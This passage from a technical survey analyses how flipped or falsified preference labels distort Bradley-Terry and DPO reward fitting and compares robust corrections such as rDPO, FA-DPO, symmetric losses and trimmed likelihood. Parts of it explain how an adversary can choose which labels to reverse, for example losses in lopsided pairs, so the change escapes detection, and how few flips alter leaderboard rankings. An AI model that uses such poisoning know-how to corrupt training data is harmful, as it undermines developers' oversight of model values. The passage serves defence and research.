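| 50 wins, 50 losses | 54 wins, 46 losses | 0 | 0.16 |
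| 95 wins, 5 losses | 91 wins, 9 losses | 2.94 | 2.31 |
| 95 wins, 5 losses | 99 wins, 1 loss | 2.94 | 4.60 |

Flipping four labels moves the estimated gap by 0.16 when the outputs are equally good. When one is much better, it moves the gap by 0.63 if the flips turn that output's wins into losses, and by 1.65 if they turn its losses into wins. In the second case, flipping its one remaining loss as well would make the estimated gap infinite.

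Suppose that 100 people rate one output on a scale from 0 to 1 and someone falsifies four of the ratings. Each can change by at most 1, so the mean moves by at most 0.04. We can't compare the 0.04 directly with the 0.16, because the first is in points on the rating scale and the second is in units of the Bradley-Terry reward. But the limit for ratings is the same at every level of quality, while the effect of the flips grows with the gap.

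The recorded win rate also moves by 0.04 in every row of the table, but the reward gap changes by different amounts. Converting the win rate back into a reward gap divides a small change by the slope of the link function. At 50% the slope is 0.25, so the gap changes by about 0.04/0.25 = 0.16. At 95% the slope is 0.0475, which gives 0.84. This estimate lies between the two actual changes because the slope varies between 91% and 99%.

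If someone flips k of n comparisons of the same pair, the fitted gap moves by at most about k/(nκ), where κ is the slope bound, as long as the change is small. With rewards between −1 and 1, κ is 0.105, so four flips in 100 can move a gap of 2, the largest possible, by about 0.38. With rewards between −3 and 3, the formula gives 16, more than the whole range from −6 to 6, so it no longer describes the actual change. A typical honest record at a gap of 6 is 100 wins in 100. Four flips reduce that to 96, for which the fitted gap is 3.18. A mean of ratings doesn't have the factor 1/κ, because least squares treats a rating as a direct measurement of the reward.

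A wrong estimate of the gap does no harm if the learner only has to pick the better of these two outputs. Someone would have to reverse 46 comparisons to put the loser ahead in the 95–5 record. When two outputs are nearly equal, reversing a single comparison can put the worse one ahead, but choosing it then makes little difference. Errors in a lopsided pair matter when the learner uses the gap to draw conclusions about other outputs.

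Suppose the cautious answer beats the outdated one 95 times in 100, the bare answer beats it 93 times in 100, and nobody compares the cautious answer with the bare one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cautious answer would be expected to beat the bare one 59% of the time. If someone reverses four of the cautious answer's wins, that estimate falls to 43%, and the bare answer ranks higher. If someone reverses four of its losses instead, the estimate rises to 88%. Four false ratings in 100 would change the difference between the two answers' mean ratings by at most 0.04.

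*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) works through a more extreme case, in which the errors come from training rather than from bad labels. In the data, output i beats output k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. One model learns 99.99% for the first pair and another learns 98.01%, both within about one percentage point of the data, and both models learn the 2% exactly. For i against j, the second model predicts an even contest and the first predicts that i wins 99.5% of the time. (The paper prints about 96%, which doesn't match its own figures, but the difference between the models is huge either way.)

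### Telling a false answer from an honest one

A false rating can stand out if it is far from the honest ones. If honest ratings of an output have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a false rating of 0 lies nine standard deviations from the mean. A developer can look for such values, or use the median, which four extreme ratings in 100 will hardly affect. Someone who wants to avoid notice has to make smaller changes to more ratings. They would have to change 80 of 100 ratings by 0.05 each to move the mean by 0.04.

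This protection is weaker when honest raters disagree as much as they did about the chatbot answers in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, because even a rating near one end of the scale may not look suspicious.

A comparison has no size, so a flipped one can't stand out as an extreme value. The closest equivalent to size is the residual, the difference between the label and the model's predicted probability, which can't exceed 1. For two equally good outputs, the residual is 0.5 in size whether the label is honest or flipped. In the 95–5 record, a win that someone turned into a loss has a large residual, but so do the five honest losses, and the labels alone don't show which losses are false. Taking the median of the 100 comparisons doesn't help either, because it shows only which output won more often, not by how much.

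Reversing losses is even harder to notice, because the false labels agree with the majority. A record with 99 wins and one loss looks more consistent than the uncorrupted one. Reversing losses also distorts the gap more than any other change in the table.

Knowing the true win rate wouldn't be enough to reliably detect four flipped comparisons from the number of wins. At a 95% win rate, the number of wins in 100 honest comparisons has a standard deviation of 2.2, so 91 and 99 are both within two standard deviations of the expected 95. At 50%, the standard deviation is 5, so four flips would change the count by less than one standard deviation.

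Evidence that a comparison was flipped therefore has to come from elsewhere. A model fitted mostly to other comparisons may confidently predict the opposite result, or a set of comparisons may be impossible to reconcile, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. HodgeRank, a method for ranking items from comparisons, separates the data into a part that a single score per item can explain and a remaining cyclic part. *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random Graphs* (2015) divides the cyclic part into inconsistencies among three items and those around longer loops. According to *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017), the cyclic part consists mainly of noise and outliers. *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014) detects bad labels by looking for a small set of wrong comparisons that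 would account for most of the cyclic part.

The thirty comparisons of the three answers about South Africa are too few to detect the adversary's reversals by checking whether the gaps add up. In the honest record, the gaps from cautious to bare and from bare to outdated add up to 0.41 less than the direct gap from cautious to outdated. The adversary's three reversals between the cautious and bare answers increase this shortfall to 1.66. But with only ten comparisons per pair, the shortfall has a standard error of about 1.5, so 1.66 would not be surprising in honest data.

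Even a much larger shortfall wouldn't reveal which pair was wrong, because changing any one of the three gaps would remove it. With more items, a corrupted pair belongs to several triangles and may be the only pair they share. But if a pair is the only link between two groups of items, no loop passes through it, so flipping it creates no inconsistency and shifts every item in one group relative to every item in the other.

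### Why thin data make a flip worse

How far a false answer moves the fitted weights depends on H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how firmly the data fix the weights in each direction. If the false answer shifts the gradient by g, the weights move by approximately −H⁻¹g. For least squares on ratings, H is the sum of φφᵀ over all ratings, and the formula is exact. For comparisons with the logistic link, H is the sum of σ′(Δ)vvᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the link, and the formula is a good approximation when the change is small.

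*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how rankings of language models would change if someone dropped, added or reversed a vote, without refitting the model each time. It also measures how much information the data contain about each item by adding up p(1 − p) over the item's comparisons, where p is the predicted chance of winning. The total is low for an item with few comparisons, and also for one with many comparisons against opponents it nearly always beats.

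For a single pair, H is the number of comparisons times the slope. If one output wins three of four comparisons, the fitted gap is 1.10, and reversing one win reduces it to 0. If it wins 300 of 400, the fitted gap is the same, but reversing one win lowers it by only 0.013. Likewise, one false rating on a scale from 0 to 1 can move a mean of four ratings by up to 0.25, but a mean of 400 by only up to 0.0025.

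Lopsided pairs also count as thin data, because each comparison carries little information. Developers who only count labels could easily overestimate how well they have covered such a pair.

With shared features, a flip on a rarely tested feature changes the reward of outputs that no rater ever saw. Suppose 1,000 pairs of answers differ only in whether they cite a source, and ten differ only in whether they are in Zulu or English. Each feature is 1 or 0, and all the pairs are close, so the slope is about 0.25. The total information is about 250 for the first feature and 2.5 for the second. One flip changes the weight on citing a source by about 0.004, but it changes the weight on Zulu by about 0.4. That raises or lowers the reward of every Zulu answer relative to every English one, including answers to prompts that are not in the data.

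If no comparison tests a direction, H has no inverse. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which adds a constant λ to H in every direction. This limits how far one flip can move the weights, but it also pulls the estimate from uncorrupted data towards zero, or towards the reference policy in the version of DPO that Yang and colleagues study.

Di and colleagues derive the same dependence for online learning. In their approximation, the latest label affects the estimate through Λ⁻¹v, where Λ is H with such a penalty included. The effect is large when earlier rounds have provided little information in the direction of v, so they conclude that the learner should trust the label less in those rounds. They also point out that an adversary who sees the chosen pair can wait for rounds in which the slope is close to κ. The flips therefore need not fall on close contests, even though most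 pairs in a long run may be close.

### How many flips change the result

A few labels can change which language model ranks first on a public leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users submit a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, found that removing two of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to a much lower-ranked model, one 43rd and the other 45th.

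Oyarhoseini and colleagues also examined reversals. With the same number of votes, three reversals changed the top model. On MT-Bench, where expert annotators judge answers to 80 designed questions, reversing 46 of 3,355 comparisons (1.4%) was enough to change it. They confirmed both results by refitting the scores after the changes, but their search is approximate, so smaller sets may exist.

The gradient explains why the two votes that Huang and colleagues removed were upsets. Removing a vote subtracts its gradient, (σ(Δ) − o)v, which is close to zero if the favourite won and close to v in size if it lost. Reversing a vote shifts the gradient by v whether or not the result was expected. For a close contest, removal has half the effect of reversal. This fits the MT-Bench results, where changing the top model took 92 removals or 46 reversals.

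A lack of data doesn't explain the result on Chatbot Arena, because GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more comparisons than any other model. Huang and colleagues find that rankings are more fragile when the scores are close, and each vote had only a tiny effect on the two leading models. Fragility at the top of a ranking is therefore partly a sign that the leaders are about equally good, in which case it matters little which comes first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that putting the lower model clearly ahead, so that the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, took 13 times as many changes on average. In several of the datasets, though, changing at most 5% of the votes was still enough.

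Whether the changes are random also matters a great deal. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 randomly selected votes, the overall ranking hardly moved. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Random flips systematically shrink the estimated gaps, but developers can correct this bias if they know the flip rate.

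Steering a trained model to an attacker's chosen policy is harder than swapping two neighbours in a ranking. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of flips this requires for log-linear DPO. The target policy must minimize the loss on the corrupted data, so the flips have to cancel the gradient of the honest data's loss at that policy. If this gradient has length G and feature vectors have length at most 1, each flip cancels at most 2β of it, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips.

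G is a sum over the whole dataset, so for data of the same kind it grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The minimum number of flips grows with G, so the limit is best read as a share of the data. Yang and colleagues cite a result showing that the number of comparisons an attacker would have to add, instead of flipping existing ones, also grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

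Yang and colleagues also note that a smaller β weakens each flip. This doesn't necessarily make the model safer, because most of G comes from honest comparisons, whose gradients contain the same factor β. A small β helps mainly when a penalty keeps the policy near the reference, since that penalty doesn't shrink with β.

The effect of flips on the gradient depends on their direction as well as their number. A hundred flips shift the gradient 100 times as far as one flip if their feature differences have the same length and direction, but only ten times as far if the differences are equally long and at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues use this to prove that some datasets are safe against any attack with a given number of flips. An attacker who can only reverse existing labels may also be unable to reach the target with any set of flips, because the dataset has no comparisons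 with the necessary feature differences.

The share of labels that must be flipped in practice is less clear. In experiments on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, Yang and colleagues redirected a small log-linear model by reversing 7 of 50 labels in one test and 10 of 401 in another. But they had built each target policy from a set of flips of that size, so they knew it was reachable. The results don't show how many flips a target chosen for other reasons would need. They also cite five experimental studies that demonstrate attacks on large models with added or reversed comparisons, so the danger isn't limited to log-linear policies. The number of flips required depends on how far the target is from the honest policy and on which comparisons the dataset contains, so no single percentage applies to all cases.

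## Correcting for random flips when the flip rate is known or estimated

Random flips bias the recorded win rate even in a large dataset, although they favour neither output. Suppose the cautious answer about the South African president beats the outdated one 90% of the time, and each label has probability q = 0.2 of being flipped. In 100 comparisons, flips turn about 18 of the 90 wins into losses but only about 2 of the 10 losses into wins. The recorded win rate is therefore 74%, and collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 90%. The fitted reward gap falls from ln(90/10) = 2.20 to ln(74/26) = 1.05.

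### Why flips shrink the reward gap

The earlier formula for the recorded win rate, q + (1 − 2q)σ(Δ), can be rewritten as

recorded win rate − ½ = (1 − 2q)(true win rate − ½).

Flips pull every win rate towards 50%, but the better output still wins most of the recorded comparisons as long as the flip rate q is below one half. The fitted reward gap between the two outputs is too small, though, and large gaps shrink the most. At q = 0.2, a gap close to 0 keeps 60% of its size, a gap of 2.20 keeps 48%, and a gap of 5 keeps 27%, which leaves 1.36. In a large sample, no fitted gap for a single pair can exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Multiplying all the fitted rewards by a constant won't repair them, because the gaps shrink by different proportions.

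The uneven shrinkage also means the recorded labels don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, even if the raters do. Suppose the true rewards are 2.00 for the cautious answer, 1.51 for the bare one and 0 for the outdated one. After flips at q = 0.2, the gap from cautious to bare is 0.29 and the gap from bare to outdated is 0.81. These add up to 1.10, but the direct gap from cautious to outdated is 0.99, and a Bradley-Terry model requires the two to be equal.

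A policy trained on these labels moves too little from the reference policy. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy gives the cautious and the outdated answer equally often. If the cautious answer has a 90% win rate in the clean labels, a policy trained on them with DPO would give that answer 90% of the time. Training on the labels with flips reduces this to 74%, which lowers the average true reward by 0.16 × 2.20 = 0.35.

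Ratings behave differently if their errors have a mean of zero. Suppose honest ratings of an output average 0.7, and each rating gets an independent error that is equally likely to raise or lower it by the same amount. The average stays at 0.7 but becomes less precise, which more ratings can fix. Comparisons can't have errors of this kind, because an error can only turn a win into a loss or a loss into a win. Rating errors don't always have a mean of zero, though. If 20% of raters read the scale upside down and give 0.3 instead of 0.7, the average falls to 0.62, the same shrinkage towards the middle that flips produce.

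### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

Let L be the ordinary loss for a recorded comparison and L′ the loss for the same comparison with the winner and loser swapped. With the logistic link, L = −log σ(Δ) and L′ = −log σ(−Δ), where Δ is now the recorded winner's reward minus the recorded loser's.

If the flip rate q is known, the recorded label has probability (1 − q)σ(Δ) + qσ(−Δ), and the exact loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the loss is lowest at the true win rate of 90%, because only a 90% win rate would become 74% after flips at q = 0.2.

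Label smoothing, which its users call conservative DPO or cDPO, replaces the exact loss with

(1 − q)L + qL′.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the cDPO loss from the exact loss with Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The cDPO loss is therefore never below the exact loss, but its minimum is in a different place. cDPO applies the flips a second time instead of undoing them. It counts each recorded win as 0.8 of a win and 0.2 of a loss, and each recorded loss as the reverse, so 74 wins and 26 losses become 74 × 0.8 + 26 × 0.2 = 64.4 wins. The fitted win rate is 64.4% and the gap is 0.59.

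Chowdhury and colleagues propose a different loss, robust DPO or rDPO:

((1 − q)L − qL′)/(1 − 2q).

Its average over the random flips is exactly the loss on the clean label. To see this, take a comparison whose clean loss is L. With probability 1 − q the label is intact and the numerator is (1 − q)L − qL′. With probability q someone or something has reversed it, so L and L′ change places and the numerator is (1 − q)L′ − qL. The average numerator is

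(1 − q)²L − q(1 − q)L′ + q(1 − q)L′ − q²L = (1 − 2q)L,

and dividing by 1 − 2q leaves L. In the example, the fitted win rate is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.90. Nothing in this proof depends on the logistic link, and Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the correction also works for training a separate reward model and for hinge and squared losses.

With the logistic link, L′ = L + Δ, because log(1 + e^Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + Δ. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

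cDPO = L + qΔ, and rDPO = L − qΔ/(1 − 2q).

So cDPO adds a penalty for putting the recorded winner ahead, and rDPO adds a reward for it. The table shows the resulting pull on Δ, the gap in favour of the recorded winner. Pull is the rate at which a comparison's loss falls as Δ grows. The flip rate is 0.2 throughout.

| Model's current probability for the recorded result | Plain loss | cDPO | rDPO | Exact loss |
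|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

With cDPO, the pull changes sign once the model gives the recorded result a probability above 1 − q. A single label therefore cannot push the gap beyond 1.39, whereas the plain loss would keep increasing it indefinitely. This is useful when each pair has only one label, and it probably explains some of cDPO's appeal. With unlimited data on one pair, though, the plain loss gives 74% and cDPO gives 64.4%, so cDPO ends up further from the truth than the plain loss, which makes no correction.

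rDPO gives every label, including the flipped ones, more influence than the plain loss does. Chowdhury and colleagues accept this because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the extra influence is in the right direction on average. But it also makes the loss noisier. For a given true gap Δ and flip rate q, the variance of the loss over the flips is q(1 − q)Δ²/(1 − 2q)², which is 0.44Δ² at q = 0.2 and 6Δ² at q = 0.4.

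Under the exact loss, labels that conflict with a confident model prediction have almost no effect on the fit. The loss's average over flips differs from the clean loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object, but this doesn't bias a large-sample fit because the minimum is still in the right place. A more practical drawback is that the exact loss isn't convex even when the reward is linear in its weights, so training may stop at a poor solution. The rDPO loss stays convex in that case because it differs from the plain loss only by a term proportional to Δ.

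### When the rDPO loss has no minimum

The same term, −qΔ/(1 − 2q), causes trouble when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights puts every recorded winner ahead of its loser. Scaling up those weights makes every Δ grow. The plain loss then approaches zero, but the term falls without limit, and so does the rDPO loss.

This can happen even when the data aren't perfectly separable. For a single pair, the loss has no lower bound whenever one output's recorded win rate is above 1 − q, because the corrected win rate would then exceed 100%. If the true win rate is 90% and q = 0.2, ten comparisons will produce nine or ten recorded wins 22% of the time, and nine wins give a corrected rate of (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 117%.

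Large language models are especially vulnerable to flipped labels, because most preference datasets contain one label per pair and a network with billions of weights can often fit nearly all of them. To limit this, developers can stop training early, cap the weights or penalize their squares. They rarely train until the loss stops falling anyway, so results about its minimum apply only roughly. Im and Li therefore analyse a finite number of training steps, for DPO and several related losses, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They describe how generalization to new comparisons worsens as the noise rate rises.

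Readers also have to check which loss a paper uses. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the rDPO loss as (1 − q)L + qL′ and credits it to Chowdhury and colleagues, but that formula is cDPO. In rDPO, the qL′ term is subtracted. We can't tell from the formula which of the two losses produced the rDPO results in the paper's comparison.

### The guarantee for rDPO

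Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the suboptimality gap of the rDPO policy is at most of order

(√ρ/(κβ(1 − 2q))) · √(d/n),

where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of weights in the policy, κ the slope bound and ρ a measure of coverage. A small ρ means that the reference policy's answers vary enough in every direction of feature space to represent the other policies in the class. The target is the policy that maximizes reward minus the Kullback-Leibler penalty, not the one with the highest reward.

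The theorem requires several things at once:

- Clean choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the flips are independent with a known rate below one half.
- The reference policy generated both answers in every pair.
- The policy is log-linear, its features and weights are bounded, and the target policy belongs to the same class.
- The reference policy covers every direction of feature space, and so does the sample. If the sample misses a direction, the bound has a further term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

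Limiting the size of the weights prevents the runaway gaps described above. The restriction to log-linear policies matters more in practice. Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error in the weights of a general neural network, but that bound contains a term that doesn't vanish as the number of comparisons grows. The theorem therefore doesn't show that rDPO converges to the right policy for a language model whose weights all change in training.

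The flip rate q affects the bound only through the factor 1/(1 − 2q). To keep the same bound, a developer needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at q = 0.1, 2.8 times at q = 0.2 and 25 times at q = 0.4.

These multiples compare two upper bounds, so the actual increase in comparisons needed for a particular pair can be different. For two equally good outputs, a Fisher information calculation gives the same multiple, 2.8 at q = 0.2. It gives 5.9 for a pair with a true win rate of 90% and 46 for one with 99%. Most of the information about the size of a large gap comes from rare losses, and flips mix these with reversed wins. In the example, about 18 of the 26 recorded losses are reversed wins, and at a 99% win rate almost all of them are.

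### What a wrong flip rate does

Developers seldom know q. If the true rate is q but they assume a rate a, rDPO fits a win rate of

½ + (true win rate − ½)(1 − 2q)/(1 − 2a).

The next table applies this to the running example, in which the true win rate is 90% and the true flip rate is 0.2.

| Assumed flip rate | Win rate fitted by cDPO | Win rate fitted by rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 80% |
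| 0.2 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 62% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 60% | No minimum |

rDPO leaves some of the shrinkage in place if the assumed flip rate is too low and exaggerates the gap if it is too high. The fit breaks down completely at an assumed rate of 0.26, not far above the true rate, so a developer who is unsure of the rate should err on the low side. An error in the rate does less harm with cDPO, but only because every positive rate pushes the estimate further in the wrong direction.

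The labels for one pair aren't enough to estimate the flip rate q. A recorded win rate of 74% is consistent with a true rate of 90% and q = 0.2, 80% and q = 0.1, or 74% and no flips. Data from many pairs provide some evidence about q, because no recorded win rate can stay above 1 − q in a large sample, and because flips prevent the score gaps inferred from win rates from adding up across pairs. Both kinds of evidence depend on the Bradley-Terry model being right. A more direct method is to include questions with obvious answers, where nearly every wrong label must be an error, but this gives the right q only if raters make errors at the same rate on the other questions.

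Published figures don't narrow down the flip rate q much. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in 20–40% of preferences, with either people or language models as raters. Over that range, the number of comparisons needed for the same rDPO bound varies ninefold. The figures also include ambiguous preferences as noise, and a developer who treats honest disagreement over close pairs as flips will overestimate q.

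Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that q is known, but they tune it in practice. For a dialogue dataset with an unknown flip rate, they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out comparisons. Random flips at a constant rate shrink all accuracies towards 50% without changing their expected order, so noise in the held-out labels isn't a serious obstacle to this tuning. But accuracy depends only on which output gets the higher reward. In the one-pair example, every assumed rate that gives a finite fit puts the same output ahead and so gets the same accuracy. Tuning can therefore find a setting that trains well, but the chosen value isn't a reliable estimate of how many labels are wrong.

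### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

A single q may be wrong for every pair even if it is right on average. Suppose two pairs both have a true win rate of 90%, but the flip rate is 0.05 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The recorded win rates are then 86% and 62%. Correcting both with the average rate of 0.2 gives 110% and 70%, so rDPO pushes the first pair's gap towards infinity and leaves the second's far too small. Besides uneven expertise, *RE-PO* lists inconsistent instructions and low-effort raters as sources of wrong labels, and neither is likely to affect all pairs equally.

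*When Human Preferences Flip* therefore gives each comparison its own flip rate, which depends on six features of the pair through a logistic function:

q(x) = σ(ω·h(x) + ω₀).

Here h(x) holds the features, and the learner estimates the weights ω and ω₀. The features are the average and absolute difference, across the two answers, of length, log-probability under the model, and implied reward under DPO. Long or improbable text may tire or confuse raters, and a small difference in reward suggests that the choice is hard.

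All six features stay the same when the two answers are swapped, so the model assumes that, for a given pair, a flip is equally likely whichever answer is truly better. It can represent raters who make more mistakes on long answers, but not raters who vote for the longer answer regardless of quality, because nearly all of their flips would favor the longer answer.

The training loss, called FA-DPO, is the exact loss from earlier with q(x) in place of q. Its pull on the reward gap is the plain DPO pull multiplied by

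(1 − 2q(x))p/((1 − 2q(x))p + q(x)),

where p is the model's probability for the recorded result. If q(x) = 0, the factor is 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. If q(x) = 0.5, it is 0 and the comparison has no effect. Above 0.5 the factor is negative, so the learner treats the recorded loser as the winner. Neither cDPO nor rDPO can do this for individual comparisons.

*When Human Preferences Flip* proves that this loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited flipped data it has the same minimum as the plain loss on unlimited clean data. This holds because, for a fixed q(x), each recorded win rate corresponds to only one true win rate. The proof excludes q(x) = 0.5, where every true win rate produces a recorded rate of 50%. It also requires the correct q(x) for every pair and a model flexible enough to represent the true preferences.

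Learning q(x) and the preferences together is harder, because different combinations can fit the same labels equally well. Replacing every p with 1 − p and every q(x) with 1 − q(x) leaves the probability of each label unchanged. Each fit therefore has an equally good counterpart in which all the preferences are reversed and most labels are errors, at least if the features don't depend on the rewards. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) describe the same ambiguity in a related method that gives each comparison its own reliability weight. They start from an ordinary DPO fit so that training settles on the solution that treats most labels as reliable.

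A second theorem in *When Human Preferences Flip* concerns how fast the flip model learns. In each step of gradient descent, the squared distance between the estimated and the correct ω falls by at least a constant proportion. The conditions are strict:

- The preference model must already give the true probability for every pair.
- The features must be bounded and must not duplicate one another.
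- No pair may be evenly matched, because flipping the results of a 50–50 contest leaves no trace. This condition appears in the proof but not in the theorem.
- The starting value of ω must be close to the correct one, since the proof establishes the necessary curvature only there.

The theorems are hard to combine into a guarantee for the whole method. The consistency result assumes a correct flip model and the convergence result assumes correct preferences, but the algorithm starts with neither and alternates between updating the two. To address this, the algorithm begins with a warm-up stage. Because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors, this stage uses what the language model has learned early in training to fit the flip model before the alternation begins. The paper's tests suggest that the warm-up matters a great deal.

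Even so, a warm-up on flipped labels doesn't produce the true probabilities. If the language model has learned the recorded win rate of 74% for a pair, a flip rate of 0 fits the labels perfectly, so the flip model makes no correction. The method can do better only if the preference model hasn't fully learned the flips, for example because the flips depend on length in a way that its rewards don't. None of the theorems shows when this happens.

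An advantage of the flip model over judging labels individually is that it pools thousands of pairs, so a learner can discover, for example, that 30% of labels on long answers are wrong without knowing which ones. It is hard to tell whether any single label was flipped. Luo and colleagues show that even if the true reward gap Δ is known and a flip is as likely as not, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|Δ|), which is 40% for a gap of 0.41 and 10% for a gap of 2.20. But the accuracy of the pooled estimate depends on the choice of features, and Luo and colleagues accordingly list FA-DPO as consistent only if its model of the flips is correct.

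### Losses that need no flip rate

Some losses make the correction unnecessary. Call a loss ℓ(Δ) symmetric if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) always equals the same constant K. Its average over random flips is then

(1 − q)ℓ(Δ) + qℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2q)ℓ(Δ) + qK.

A loss is symmetric if L and L′, its values under a comparison's two possible labels, always sum to a constant K. Random flips at any rate q below one half rescale the expected value of such a loss and add a constant, so the same scores still minimize it. The sigmoid loss ℓ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the gap between the two items' scores, is symmetric with K = 1. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, because L + L′ grows with the size of the gap.

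*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies this property to preference learning. It also covers flips that are more likely in one direction, for example because raters favour the answer they read second. Swapping the two answers along with the label doesn't change the loss, so training on the original data is equivalent to training with a random half of the comparisons swapped. If the original order was also random, and flips affect 30% of the comparisons in which the first answer is truly better and 10% of those in which the second is, the result is equivalent to a constant flip rate of 20%. Swapping doesn't remove a preference for longer answers, because the longer answer stays longer in either position.

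With a symmetric loss, the learner recovers which output is better but not by how much, even from unlimited clean data. If the first output truly wins with probability p, the average loss on clean labels is pℓ(Δ) + (1 − p)ℓ(−Δ) = (2p − 1)ℓ(Δ) + (1 − p)K. For any p above one half, the best Δ is the one that minimizes ℓ(Δ). With the sigmoid loss, that gap is infinite whether the output wins 51% or 99% of the time.

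In DPO the gap determines how far the policy should move from the reference, so with a symmetric loss that distance depends on other choices, such as when to stop training. Symmetric losses are also harder to optimize. A convex symmetric loss has to be a straight line, which has no minimum unless it is flat, so usable symmetric losses aren't convex. The sigmoid loss is almost flat at both ends, so a comparison whose label strongly contradicts the model's prediction barely changes the model. This limits the damage if the label is false but slows learning if it is true.

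## Discounting or removing suspect comparisons

Corrections for random flips use an average flip rate, such as one for the whole dataset or one for all long answers, so they offer little protection against an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. Other methods limit the influence of individual comparisons. Trimmed maximum likelihood, R3M and reliability-weighted DPO discount comparisons whose labels disagree with the fitted model. Trim-K ignores the labels and removes the comparisons that could do the most damage if their labels were false.

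### Refitting without the worst-fitting comparisons

Trimmed maximum likelihood needs one number from the developer: the corrupted fraction ε, or an upper bound on it. It looks for the weights and the set of (1 − ε)N comparisons that together have the highest likelihood. Nobody can try every set, since there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to leave 50 comparisons out of 1,000. Mandal and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps, a heuristic that *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (2022) describes for a wider class of regression models:

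1. Hold the weights fixed, compute the model's probability for each recorded result, and keep the (1 − ε)N comparisons with the highest probabilities.
2. Hold this set fixed and refit the weights to it by maximum likelihood.

The rounds stop when one raises the log-likelihood by at most ε². A comparison left out of one round can return in the next.

Neither step can lower the likelihood, but the procedure can still miss the best solution, because each step finds the best answer given the result of the other, and a better solution may require changing both at once. The starting point can also affect the result. Mandal and colleagues start with all weights at zero, which gives every recorded result a probability of 50%, so their choice of the first set of comparisons is arbitrary.

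The procedure provably reaches an approximate stationary point, where a small move towards the true weights would raise the log-likelihood of the kept comparisons only slowly, at a rate roughly proportional to ε. This guarantees that the fitted weights are near the true ones only if the data also cover every feature well enough. The guarantees for the final policy also rely on this condition.

In the earlier example, four of 100 comparisons of the same two outputs were reversed. The table shows the fitted reward gap before and after trimming the four worst-fitting comparisons.

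| Honest record | Recorded data | Gap in the honest record | Plain fit | Fit after trimming four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 54–46 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 95–5 | 95–5, no reversals | 2.94 | 2.94 | 4.55 |
| 95–5 | 91–9 | 2.94 | 2.31 | 2.90 |
| 95–5 | 99–1 | 2.94 | 4.60 | No finite value |

Trimming removes votes for the less popular output first. This almost repairs the 91–9 record, where the adversary turned wins into losses. It makes the other three fits worse, including the one without any false labels, because it mistakes honest upsets for errors. In the last row it removes the only remaining loss and three wins, which leaves 96–0. (Mandal and colleagues cap the size of the weights, so their fitted gap would stop at the cap.)

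When the data contain many different pairs, the developer trims a share of the whole dataset, removing the comparisons with the lowest probabilities under the model. In most of these, the preferred output is the one the model scores much lower. Flipped labels between nearly equal outputs mostly remain, because the model gives either result a probability of about 50%.

An attacker who can rewrite outputs as well as labels can create a false comparison with features so extreme that it outweighs many honest ones, pulls the fit towards itself and then fits well. Mandal and colleagues note that alternating between the two steps works only when the corruption affects labels alone, so they clean the features first. They split the data into three parts and use one to estimate how much the feature differences vary in each direction, with a method that tolerates corruption. They rescale the second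 part so that the variation is about equal in all directions, filter out comparisons with extreme features, and run the trimmed fit on those that remain. They use the third part to learn the policy.

### An offset for every comparison

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep all the comparisons but give each one an offset δ, which stands for whatever made the rater depart from the Bradley-Terry model. If Δ is the recorded winner's reward minus the recorded loser's, the probability of the recorded result becomes σ(Δ + δ). A large enough offset could explain any label, so their method, R3M, charges for offsets in proportion to their size. Each comparison contributes

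−log σ(Δ + δ) + λ|δ|

to the loss. This kind of charge, an L1 penalty, makes many offsets exactly zero if λ is large enough. R3M doesn't need to know how many labels are false, but somebody has to choose λ.

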